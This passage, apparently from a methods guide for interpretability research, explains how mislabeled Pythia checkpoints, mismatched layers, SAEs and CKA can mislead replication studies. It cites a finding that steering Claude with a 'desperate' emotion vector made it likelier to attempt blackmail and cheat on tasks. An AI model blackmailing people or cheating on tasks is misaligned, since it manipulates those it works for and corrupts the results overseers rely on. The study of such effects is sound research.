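The training step in a checkpoint's name can be wrong. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that 10 of 40 BLOOM checkpoints were byte-for-byte duplicates. It excluded both checkpoints in each pair because the correct label could not be determined.

Pythia-2.8B has a more complicated fault. In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, William Li (2026) examined five versions of the model on Hugging Face, where developers share most open models.

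| Version | Standard model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. pythia-2.7b | No fault found | No fault found |
| 2. pythia-2.8b-v0 | Identical to version 1 | Identical to version 1 |
| 3. neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b | Every checkpoint is a copy of a final checkpoint from version 1 | Same fault |
| 4. neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1 | Every checkpoint is the same, and almost equal to the final deduplicated one | No fault found |
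| 5. pythia-2.8b | Depends on the file format | No fault found |

Most people would download version 5, whose standard model came in three sets of files. The single safetensors file and the PyTorch file had the same fault as version 4. The third set, a safetensors copy split into several parts, contained the deduplicated model's weights for the same step.

The two faults cause different mistakes. If every label points to the same weights, every measurement stays constant through training. A researcher who began measuring at step 10,000 might conclude that a direction had formed early and stayed stable. With the split files, the series looks normal because the weights change and the loss falls, but it belongs to the other model. Anyone who used those files to compare standard and deduplicated Pythia-2.8B would find perfect agreement. Xun (2026) avoided such errors in *Lagged Coupling* only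 by hashing every weight file before measuring anything.

EleutherAI may have trained the deduplicated model on the standard Pile by mistake, as other researchers had suspected. To test this, Li trained from the published step-0 weights on each version of the data and checked which result was closer to the published checkpoint. He treated all of a model's weights as one vector and computed the cosine and the distance between vectors.

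Training on the standard data came closer in all five hardware and software setups where he tried both datasets. With 16 GPUs, the distance was 2.36 for the standard data and 2.63 for the deduplicated data. As a control, he repeated the test on the deduplicated 70M model, which nobody suspected. After 1,000 steps, the distance was 113 for the deduplicated data and 122 for the standard data, so the method can point to the right dataset.

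None of Li's runs reproduced the published weights exactly. The way the hardware grouped its calculations affected the distance more than the data did, changing it from 3.75 to 2.36 for the standard data, so comparisons are fair only between runs with the same setup. Li calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive. If he is right, the current version of Pythia has no 2.8B model trained on deduplicated text, and any differences studies found between the 2.8B models labeled standard and deduplicated need another explanation.

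Li noted in February 2026 that EleutherAI was fixing the corrupt files. Xun cites a March 6 report on EleutherAI's GitHub page that still described the PyTorch files as identical from step 0 to about step 6,300. Researchers should therefore check the files rather than assume the repair is complete.

Even one mislabeled file can produce a false date. Biderman and colleagues found that after about step 65,000, models of 2.8B parameters and above began to show a link between accuracy on some tasks and how often the relevant terms occur in the Pile. Suppose the file labeled step 32,000 for the 2.8B model contained the final weights. Someone repeating the analysis would see the effect at step 32,000, about half the true number of steps, and every other measure would also seem to have reached its final value by then.

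### The wrong training data under the right name

The smallest models had a different problem. Until February 27, 2026, the address for standard Pythia-14M led to a model trained on the deduplicated Pile, according to a correction on the page for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M*. EleutherAI has since moved that model to a new address and replaced it with a standard one. Pythia Paths reports the same swap for 31M. In July 2026, the page for *Pythia-14M-deduped* still said the model had no standard counterpart.

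The mix-up affects PolyPythias. Pythia Paths traced the archived evaluations and found that seed 0 at 14M and 31M was the deduplicated model, while seeds 1 to 9 were trained on the standard Pile. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each seed with seed 0, so every agreement score they report at those two sizes reflects a change in data as well as seed. Their results for 70M, 160M and 410M are unaffected. For the two smallest sizes, a researcher can use the new seed 0 or compare seeds 1 to 9 with one another.

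The problem also affects earlier work on single models. Rivière and Trott's 2025 analysis of two heads in layer 3 used the main release of Pythia-14M. If they downloaded it from the usual address, they studied a model trained on deduplicated data. Someone who loads the same name today gets a different model. The corresponding heads may be in another layer of that model, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the finding failed to replicate.

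### Step labels, starting weights and number formats

In the first public version of Pythia, now called v0, the step labels for the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models are twice the number of updates to the weights. EleutherAI trained these three models with batches of about 4 million tokens, so they reached 300 billion tokens in 71,500 steps. It then doubled their labels so that equal labels would mean equal amounts of text across models. The checkpoint labeled step 1,000 in Pythia-1.4B-v0 therefore comes from step 500, and was trained on as much text as step 1,000 of the other models but with half as many updates.

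EleutherAI replaced the v0 files with the current version on March 31, 2023, under the same names, so papers from before that date describe different weights. Some also use older model names, because until January 2023 the 1B model was called 800M and the 12B model was called 13B.

In the current version of Pythia, the two largest models, 6.9B and 12B, started from a different distribution of random weights than the smaller ones. Pythia Paths reports that their configuration files omit a setting that fixes this distribution in the smaller models. If a feature appears earlier in the 6.9B model than in the 1.4B model, the cause could be size or the starting weights.

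EleutherAI trained the 1B model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a wider range than the one used for the other sizes, after a spike in the loss that it could not otherwise resolve. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) excludes the 1B model from every comparison across sizes. Of the eight original sizes, that leaves 70M, 160M, 410M and 1.4B as the safest set for studying how size affects timing.

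### Checks before the first measurement

Five checks would catch most of these faults. They cost little compared with repeating a study.

1. **Pin the revision.** A branch name such as "main" or "step3000" can lead to new files whenever the developer changes them. A commit identifier, the code that Hugging Face assigns to each saved state of a repository, always leads to the same ones. Even names that should be equivalent may not be. In the deduplicated 70M repository, "main" and "step143000" point to different commits, and their safetensors files differ.

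2. **Hash every weight file.** A hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short code, and a change to the file almost certainly changes the code. Hugging Face publishes the hash of each weight file, as on EleutherAI's page for Pythia-2.8B. A file for that model takes up 5.7 gigabytes, so comparing the published hashes first avoids downloading about 875 gigabytes to check 154 checkpoints. The researcher should then hash each downloaded file to confirm that it matches.

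3. **Require all hashes in a run to differ.** This catches the BLOOM duplicates and the repeated Pythia-2.8B files. Comparing hashes between runs as well would have caught the deduplicated weights in the standard repository. But different hashes do not guarantee different weights, because the same weights saved in another format have another hash. A near-copy also passes. Li found a cosine above 0.99 between the standard model in version 4 and the final deduplicated model, when two separate v0 runs had a cosine of about 0.45. The weights of late checkpoints should therefore be compared directly too. Early ones are less informative, since those two v0 runs still had a cosine of 0.99 at step 1,000.

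4. **Confirm that the loss falls along the series.** An untrained model spreads its predictions almost evenly over the vocabulary. With the 50,304 entries in the readout of Pythia-160M, its loss should be near ln(50,304), or about 10.8. A much lower loss at step 0 means that the file contains a trained model. The loss need not fall at every checkpoint, as the spikes in two of the 410M seeds show. EleutherAI publishes training curves for several sizes to compare against, but for two sizes the published record combines more than one run.

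5. **Record the file format loaded.** Hugging Face's Transformers library normally prefers a safetensors file to a PyTorch file. On Pythia-2.8B, a conversion program added the safetensors copy after the original upload, and a later repair to one copy does not repair the other. Choosing the format explicitly, and reporting it, lets other researchers load the same weights.

None of these five checks can show which text a model was trained on. The mislabeled Pythia-14M would have passed them all, because it was a complete and healthy run on the wrong version of the Pile. For a small model, a researcher can repeat Li's test by training from step 0 on each candidate dataset for a few hundred steps. For a larger model, the practical options are to read the developer's correction notes and to avoid basing a claim about training data on a single pair of models.

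## Repeating a concept finding in another model family

The most direct way to test a concept finding in another model is to repeat the full procedure using the new model's activations. The two models don't need to share coordinates, because the researcher compares results, such as how well a direction tracks human ratings, rather than the vectors. Using a learned map to transfer the first model's direction is a different test, since it reuses the old direction. When repeating the procedure, the researcher has to adapt many settings that have no exact equivalent in the new model, and these choices can determine whether the finding seems to replicate.

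### Translating the settings

Replications usually match layers by relative depth, because the same layer number can fall at different relative depths in different models. Under this rule, layer ℓ of a model with L layers corresponds to layer ℓ × M/L of a model with M layers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic extracted directions for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at a layer they described only as about two thirds of the way through. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the work in Gemma-2-27B, which has 46 layers, and therefore used layer 31. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, layer 31 is almost at the end.

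Matching layers by relative depth is a convention, and two models may reach the same stage of processing at different fractions of their layers. A researcher can guard against this, as Hollowell did, by choosing one layer in advance and also reporting the result at every other layer. The similarities between Hollowell's emotion vectors were almost identical from layer 27 to layer 34, so a slightly different choice of layer would have made little difference.

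Differences between tokenizers cause problems for any procedure that counts tokens or uses a token's probability. Some tokenizers treat a line break as one token, and others merge it with the spaces around it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) studies how models keep track of line length. For every model, it treats any token whose text contains a line break as a line break and adds up the probabilities of all such tokens. If an answer takes several tokens, a researcher can add their log probabilities, as Berg and Kaiser (2026) do in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*.

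A steering vector of fixed length can be a strong push in one place and a negligible one in another. In Gemma-2-27B, Hollowell found that the average length of the residual-stream vector grows from about 940 at layer 0 to 19,400 at layer 31. A steering vector of length 100 would be 11% of the first figure and 0.5% of the second. Berg and Kaiser therefore scale the vector v to the model:

added vector = d × ρ × R × v/‖v‖

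R is the typical (root-mean-square) length of the activations on neutral text at the layer they steered, d is the dose, and ρ is a fraction. For each model, they set ρ to the highest value at which the model's text was still coherent and its mood had detectably changed. Their random control directions had the same length.

Berg and Kaiser asked each model to describe two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. In one version, the model wrote the descriptions without steering. They then had it process the finished text again, steering it toward a pleasant or unpleasant state only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they turned steering off and asked it to choose a zone. The earlier steering robustly shifted the choice in five of seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Qwen3-14B did show the effect, so the model family alone cannot explain the result in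 Qwen3-32B. Berg and Kaiser steered only at the middle layer, so another layer might have worked in the two models without a robust effect.

The new model may also lack the behavior under study. In OLMo-2-32B, this effect on choice was nearly absent before instruction training and emerged mainly during direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If someone compared a finished assistant from one family with an untuned model from another, they could mistake a difference in training stage for a difference between families.

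By default, the interpretability library TransformerLens merges a model's final normalization step into its readout matrix. A researcher who multiplies an emotion vector by that matrix to see which words the vector promotes may therefore apply the normalization unintentionally, which can change the results. When Hollowell applied it in Gemma-2-27B, "guilt" dropped out of the five tokens that the guilt vector promoted most.

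### Emotion vectors in three open models

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in activations on emotionally neutral dialogues. Finally, they computed the principal components of the resulting vectors. The first component is the direction along which the vectors vary most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most. An emotion's position on the first component correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant the emotion is), and its position on the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal (how activated a person feels).

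Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the procedure in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They had each model write a set of stories, then ran both models on both sets.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma-2-27B | Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Assistant | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
| Stories per emotion | 1,200 | 1,200 | 9 in each set | 9 in each set |
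| Writer of the stories | Claude | Claude | Apertus or Gemma | Apertus or Gemma |
| Layer | About two thirds deep | 31 of 46, fixed in advance | Best of 31 | Best of 40 |
| Correlation with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Correlation with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The main axis tracks valence in all three open models, but the exact ranking of models by correlation means little. The 0.83 correlation is the best result from 40 layers and two sets of stories, while Claude's 0.81 comes from a single layer. The studies also used different human ratings. Hollowell and Sofroniew et al. had ratings for only 45 of the emotions, and Hollowell's 95% interval for the valence correlation, 0.54 to 0.85, includes Claude's value.

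The correlation with valence reached similar peaks in the two smaller models, but at different depths. In Apertus-8B, it stayed near zero through the first half of the network, then passed 0.60 at layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked between layers 13 and 16 of 42. On the stories written by Apertus, Gemma's correlation had fallen almost to zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. A researcher who matched layers by relative depth would have tested layer 21 in Apertus, where the finding replicates, and layer 28 in Gemma, where it would have seemed to fail on those stories.

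Gemma's later layers could still contain a valence signal despite such a failure. The first component only captures what varies most, and in those layers another property may vary more than valence. Fitting a direction to the human ratings and testing it on emotions left out of the fit would show whether the signal is there.

The valence direction also changed from layer to layer. For Apertus-8B on its own stories, the directions at any two layers had a cosine of at most 0.49 in magnitude. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the direction they recovered in this case may be noise, which is plausible with only nine stories per emotion. Until someone repeats the test with more stories, extracting a new direction at each layer is safer than assuming that one direction works throughout the model.

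The correlation for arousal depended heavily on which model wrote the stories. The best correlations were 0.17 and 0.21 on stories by Apertus, and 0.45 and 0.41 on stories by Gemma. Both models did better with Gemma's stories, so the difference can't be explained by each model responding best to its own writing.

Hollowell's correlation of 0.67 for arousal is close to the original 0.66, but he does not count it as replicated because it appeared only in later layers and only when he computed the components from all 171 emotions. As Choi and Weber (2026) describe in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, a study by Sun and colleagues recovered valence and arousal structure in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. However, no single component in those models matched arousal well. Sun and colleagues had used 27 emotions, and when Hollowell recomputed the components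 from random sets of 27, his median correlation fell to 0.43. The apparent difference between models could therefore be due to the number of emotions used.

To test how much of the shared structure a network has to compute, Hollowell averaged Gemma's token vectors over the same stories before any layer had processed them. The first component already correlated with valence at 0.48, so part of the agreement between models could come from which words appear in happy and sad stories. The correlation for arousal was only 0.18 before the layers and rose to 0.67 at layer 31. Without this baseline, a replication cannot separate what the layers compute from what the stories' vocabulary supplies.

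Neither replication included steering. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering with a "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to attempt blackmail and to cheat on tasks, and that claim remains untested in Apertus and these two Gemma models. Berg and Kaiser showed that a valence direction can influence choices in other model families, but those choices are a different behavior from blackmail and cheating.

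### Inert features and a guaranteed result

A result can also repeat because the procedure limits how much it can vary. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026), Sarkar and Deka estimated how strongly each SAE feature affects a model's output using attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of changing each feature instead of making every change separately. Features that scored above a threshold counted as causal, and the remaining features that fired counted as inert.

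| Model | Dictionary in use | Inert share of features in use | Type of SAE | Where it reads | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 97.5% | 97.95% | JumpReLU | Residual stream | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 97.86% | TopK | MLP output | 72% |
| Pythia-410M | 42.0% | 95.23% | TopK | MLP output | 46% |

The inert shares are within three percentage points of one another even though the SAEs differ greatly. (The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and JumpReLU and TopK are two ways of keeping most features at zero.) But Sarkar and Deka set the threshold separately for each model so that 2% of its dictionary would pass. If u is the share of the dictionary in use, then

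inert share = 1 − 0.02/u

For Gemma this gives 1 − 0.02/0.975 = 97.95%, and for Pythia 1 − 0.02/0.42 = 95.2%. The formula reproduces all three results but uses no information about what the features do. Sarkar and Deka acknowledge that their threshold fixes the number of causal features, and they attribute Pythia's lower figure to the 58% of its dictionary that rarely or never fires. A model whose features had much larger or smaller effects would have produced the same number, so the agreement cannot be evidence that the finding extends beyond Gemma, although they treat it as such.

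Sarkar and Deka also compared SAEs of different widths in Gemma-2-2B, keeping the threshold fixed. The widest SAE had 64 times as many features as the narrowest and 15.6 times as many in use, but only 4.35 times as many above the threshold. Repeating the comparison in Llama and Pythia-410M would be a real test, because the result could have come out differently. However, they used only one width for each of those models.

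The SAEs were mismatched because training one takes a lot of compute, and researchers tend to use whatever is already public for the new model. Sarkar and Deka wrote that no public residual-stream SAE existed for a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B. But the public collection Llama Scope had one for each of that model's 32 layers, so they could have matched both the type of activation and the depth more closely. Even then, individual features might not have corresponded, because SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds can learn different features.

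### Counting characters in five families

In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a language model tracks the number of characters since the last line break, which helps it continue text wrapped to a fixed width. When they averaged the activations for each count, the averages lay along a smooth curve, which they called a manifold. T-Tech looked for the same curve in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

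T-Tech first checked whether the models could predict line breaks. It wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of 150 characters and measured how often a model predicted a break where one belonged. It then trained linear probes at each layer to predict the character count. The probes are scored by R², the share of the variation in the count that they explain.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer for the probe | Relative depth | R² |
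|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 of 42 | 26% | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 of 36 | 14% | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 5 of 32 | 16% | 0.791 |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 3 of 12 | 25% | 0.744 |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 6 of 24 | 25% | 0.724 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64 to 75% across the family | 18 of 34 | 53% | 0.491 |
| GPT-2 | 12 to 20% across sizes | 6 of 12 | 50% | 0.363 |

GPT-2's weak signal is much less surprising given that it rarely predicts the line breaks. Model size doesn't explain this, because the largest GPT-2 scored 19.7% and the much smaller Pythia-410M scored 63.8%. T-Tech suspects that GPT-2 saw too little text with regular line breaks. Training the same architecture separately on text with and without regular line breaks would test this.

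The best layer was a quarter of the way through both Pythia models, so relative depth transferred well within that family. Across families, the best layer's relative depth ranged from 14% to 53%. It differed widely even between the two Gemma models, so someone who probed only at the best relative depth from Gemma-2-9B would have missed Gemma-3-4B's best layer.

The behavior test and the probe also ranked the models differently. Pythia-160M had a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410M but predicted far fewer of the line breaks. It may represent the count without having learned to use it at the end of a line. Gemma-3-4B comes from a family that predicts line breaks well, yet its count was hard to decode linearly.

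The curve appeared in most of the models. Three principal components captured 94 to 98% of the variation in the averaged activations, compared with 79% in GPT-2. T-Tech also reports that the curve turns counterclockwise in Llama and Qwen but clockwise in Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. This difference is meaningless, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and reversing one sign reverses the rotation. The signs do not affect how steadily the curve turns. In Llama, 99% of the steps from one count to the next went in the same direction, compared with 58% in GPT-2, not far from the 50% that random turning would produce.

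In the three strongest models, the curve would complete a full turn about every 155 characters, close to the line length of 150. The models may adapt the curve to the width of the text, or a smooth path through 150 points may just make roughly one turn. Repeating the test with 80-character lines would help decide between these explanations.

### Anthropic's SAE features in Llama

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, claimed that SAEs find interpretable features in large models and that these features can steer the output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, retested both claims on Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope SAEs.

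The basic claims held. Feature 9463 in layer 18, labeled as mentions of coffee, fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese. It fired more strongly on sentences that were more closely related to coffee. Amplifying it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

Other features did not match their labels, which another language model had written after reading texts that activate the features. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. The feature apparently tracks the letters "coff", which would explain both the activation and the steering result, so only the label was wrong.

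This makes labels a poor way to find the same feature in a second model. More than 150 of the Llama features had labels that mentioned coffee. Ronge and colleagues took five of these from layer 18 and chose ten terms to suit each label. Only two of the five lists activated the feature with the matching label most strongly. Labels can also fail when the language changes. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), Karne tested Gemma-3-27B features whose labels described a meaning. The features failed to fire on that meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as on English paraphrases.

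Steering was hard to control. Amplifying the tennis feature by a coefficient of 1 changed the model's stated favorite sport from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at 2. A feature for hypothetical statements needed a coefficient of 15. These coefficients cannot be compared with Anthropic's, because Anthropic set a feature to a multiple of its maximum activation, while Ronge and colleagues multiplied the feature's current output.

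Ronge and colleagues selected their examples by hand, so their results show that such failures exist but not how common they are. They argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to rely on the method for safety. The failures may come from the SAEs rather than from Llama. Each Llama Scope SAE has about 32,000 features, while Anthropic's largest had about 34 million for a single layer.

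### What CKA measures

All four cases changed the model's data, size and design at once, so none can show which difference mattered. A broader approach is to measure how similar many pairs of models are at each stage of processing. The standard measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X contain one model's activations for n inputs, with one row per input, and let Y contain the other model's activations for the same inputs. After subtracting the average of each column,

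CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is an equivalent way to compute it. For each model, take the dot product of every pair of inputs, which gives an n × n table, and then find the cosine between the two tables. CKA is 1 if the models arrange the inputs in the same way up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if their activations are linearly unrelated. The models can have different widths.

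A high CKA does not show that two models share a particular direction. Suppose four replies cover every combination of cheerful or gloomy and sycophantic or honest. Model A represents mood as +3 or −3 on one axis and sycophancy as +1 or −1 on another. Model B has the same mood axis but doesn't represent sycophancy. Their CKA is 36²/(√(36² + 4²) × 36), or about 0.994. Van der Ben and colleagues found a similar limit within a single model, Gemma-4-E4B, where CKA between any two layers was at least 0.73 even though the main axis stopped tracking valence partway through.

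A high CKA does not show that two models learned anything in common. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while versions with random weights averaged 0.864. Reports of CKA between two trained models should therefore include the value for untrained copies.

### Before and after the answer forms

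Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers in two at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before this point and 0.274 in the layers after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. All the activations came from the last token of the problem, not from text the model generated.

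Usama and Chang conclude that findings about how models process input should generalize across designs, while findings about late-layer reasoning probably will not. Their conclusion is better treated as a guide to where replication may be harder than as a firm boundary. The early-layer value is barely above the 0.864 for untrained models. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the late-layer value of 0.274 unless the result depends strongly on how they divided the layers. And the last layers prepare scores for each model's own vocabulary, so different tokenizers could lower the similarity even if the models reasoned alike.

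The replications only partly fit this guide. In five of the seven models T-Tech probed, the character count was easiest to read in the first third of the layers. But valence in Apertus-8B emerged in the second half of the network and still matched human ratings about as well as in Claude. A single direction can therefore recur in another model's late layers even if most of the rest of those layers differs.

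Usama and Chang compared models with two attention designs, multi-head and grouped-query. An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, and copies information from their values. Each head has its own keys and values in multi-head attention, while several heads share a set in grouped-query attention to save memory. Usama and Chang switched off individual heads in six models and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. The most influential head changed 13 to 19 answers in the four models they labeled multi-head, but only 6 in each of the two they labeled grouped-query. On this evidence, a finding about a single important head might not carry over to a grouped-query model.

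But three of the labels appear to be wrong. According to their developers' specifications, both Qwen2.5 models in the multi-head group use grouped-query attention, and the first Gemma 2B shares one set of keys and values among all its heads. With these corrections, the grouped-query models range from 6 to 19 changed answers, and the only true multi-head model, SmolLM2-1.7B, falls within that range at 14. Testing whether the type of attention matters would require two models that differ only in that respect.

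## Matching learned features between models

Repeating a procedure works for a concept researchers can name in advance, such as valence. SAE features have no names or fixed order, so researchers must first pair them up to know whether a second model has the same ones. Labels are unreliable for this, as the "coffee" feature that fired on "coffin" showed, and the two models' feature directions are in different coordinates. But both models can process the same text, so researchers usually compare which text the features fire on.

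### Pairing features by correlation

Let uᵢ(t) be the activation of feature i in model A on token t, and vⱼ(t) the activation of feature j in model B on the same token. Their Pearson correlation is

r(i, j) = meanₜ[(uᵢ(t) − ūᵢ)(vⱼ(t) − v̄ⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

where ūᵢ and v̄ⱼ are the features' average activations and σᵢ and σⱼ their standard deviations. The maximum pairwise Pearson correlation (MPPC) of feature i is its highest correlation with any feature in model B:

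MPPC(i) = maxⱼ r(i, j)

Suppose a text has six tokens and a feature in model A fires on the two hot drinks.

| Feature | coffee | tea | car | the | ran | blue | Correlation with A's feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, hot drinks | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Model B, feature 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Model B, feature 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Model B, feature 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |

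Every feature has an average activation of 1. For feature 1, the products of the deviations add up to 10, and each feature's squared deviations add up to 14, so the correlation is 10/14, or 0.71. The MPPC is 0.88, the correlation between the hot-drinks feature and a feature that fires only on coffee. Feature 1 fires on both drinks but has a lower correlation because it responds more strongly to tea. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that two features have the same meaning, as Olah and colleagues warned.

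Multiplying all of a feature's activations by a constant leaves the correlation unchanged, so differences in scale between models don't affect the matching. But the matching is one-sided, so several features in A can match the same feature in B, and matching from B to A can give different pairs.

### Pythia against Mamba

Wang and colleagues used the MPPC in 2024 to compare Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of 130 million parameters. Both models were trained on the Pile, use the same tokenizer and have residual streams of width 768. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, then ran both models on a million tokens of web text. They also made three other comparisons for context.

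| Pythia-160M's features against | Average MPPC |
|---|---|
| Features of new SAEs, trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Features of a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Single neurons instead of features, Pythia against Mamba | Near 0 |

Retraining the SAEs on the same model gives an average best-match score of only 0.81. Using a new Pythia seed lowers the average by 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by a further 0.02. The true effect of the architecture may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidates for the best match. The neuron comparison is a weak control because it does not show how unrelated SAE features would score.

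To look for features that depend on the architecture, Wang and colleagues subtracted each feature's MPPC with the second Pythia from its MPPC with Mamba. The difference was near zero for more than 60% of features and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. Some of the rest matched the second Pythia much better than they matched Mamba, and these are the best candidates for features that a transformer learns and Mamba does not.

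The average depends heavily on how simple the features are. Pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly detected a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features typically had an MPPC between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features could respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it, such as coffee and tea. Most features below about 0.2 had no discernible meaning. A feature for an abstract concept such as sycophancy might therefore score well below 0.74 even if both models represent the concept.

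A feature in layer ℓ of Pythia most often matched one near layer 2ℓ of Mamba, which supports pairing layers by relative depth for these two models. Wang and colleagues obtained similar but slightly lower correlations with RWKV, which is also recurrent.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the induction circuit, which predicts B after A if A was followed by B earlier in the text, in Mamba, which has no attention heads. Each Mamba layer carries a running state from token to token and mixes neighboring tokens with a short convolution. When Wang and colleagues replaced layer 17's state just before the second A with the state from a text that had a different token in B's place, the score for B fell by 8 to 10 points. Replacing the state in any other layer had a much smaller effect. The convolution combines A and B and writes them into the state at the token after B, and the model retrieves B from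 the state when it reaches the second A. In a transformer, a previous-token head and an induction head perform these steps. The two architectures therefore use the same algorithm with different components, although Wang and colleagues made this comparison by hand, without a numerical measure of similarity.

### Comparing whole feature spaces

Matching features one at a time does not show whether the two models arrange them in the same way. For example, the features for anger and rage might point in similar directions in one model but not in the other. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on eight pairs of models. They paired features by highest correlation and then compared the decoder directions of the paired features using two measures that ignore rotation:

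- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the weighted sums of those dimensions that correlate most strongly between the models, and averages the correlations.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between every two features within each model and correlates the two lists.

For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both results are far above chance, but the low RSA means that the distances between features agree only weakly. Middle layers were generally the most similar.

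Groups of related features also matched. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 pairs of emotion features had an SVCCA similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling the pairs. Country features also matched well in Pythia, with a score of 0.72, compared with 0.14 after shuffling. They did not match convincingly between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, where 21 pairs scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling.

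These results describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no strongly activating word in common, and cases in which several features were matched to the same partner. In most comparisons, 10 to 30% of the pairs remained. Shuffling the remaining pairs shows that the pairing matters, but it can't show how many of the discarded features lack a counterpart. The method also needs a shared tokenizer, so it can't compare Llama with Qwen, for example.

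### Two SAEs on the same model

A feature can fail to match because the second model lacks it or because the second SAE did not learn it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) isolated the second cause by training several SAEs on one model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed.

When two SAEs are trained on the same model, their feature directions lie in the same space and can be compared by cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and called a feature shared if both runs gave it the same partner with cosines of at least 0.7. In an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared with an SAE trained from a second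 seed, compared with 42% in a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the second SAE fired on short fragments inside longer words. A feature's absence from one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

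Larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty (the design described at the start) overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations for each token.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2 to measure how reliably each feature reappears across SAEs. A feature's reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. They called a feature stable if this probability was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

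Deleting stable features damaged the SAE's reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable features, a ratio chosen to allow for the unstable features' weaker and less frequent activity. Unstable features mostly detected surface patterns. Automatically written explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features but only 11% of stable ones.

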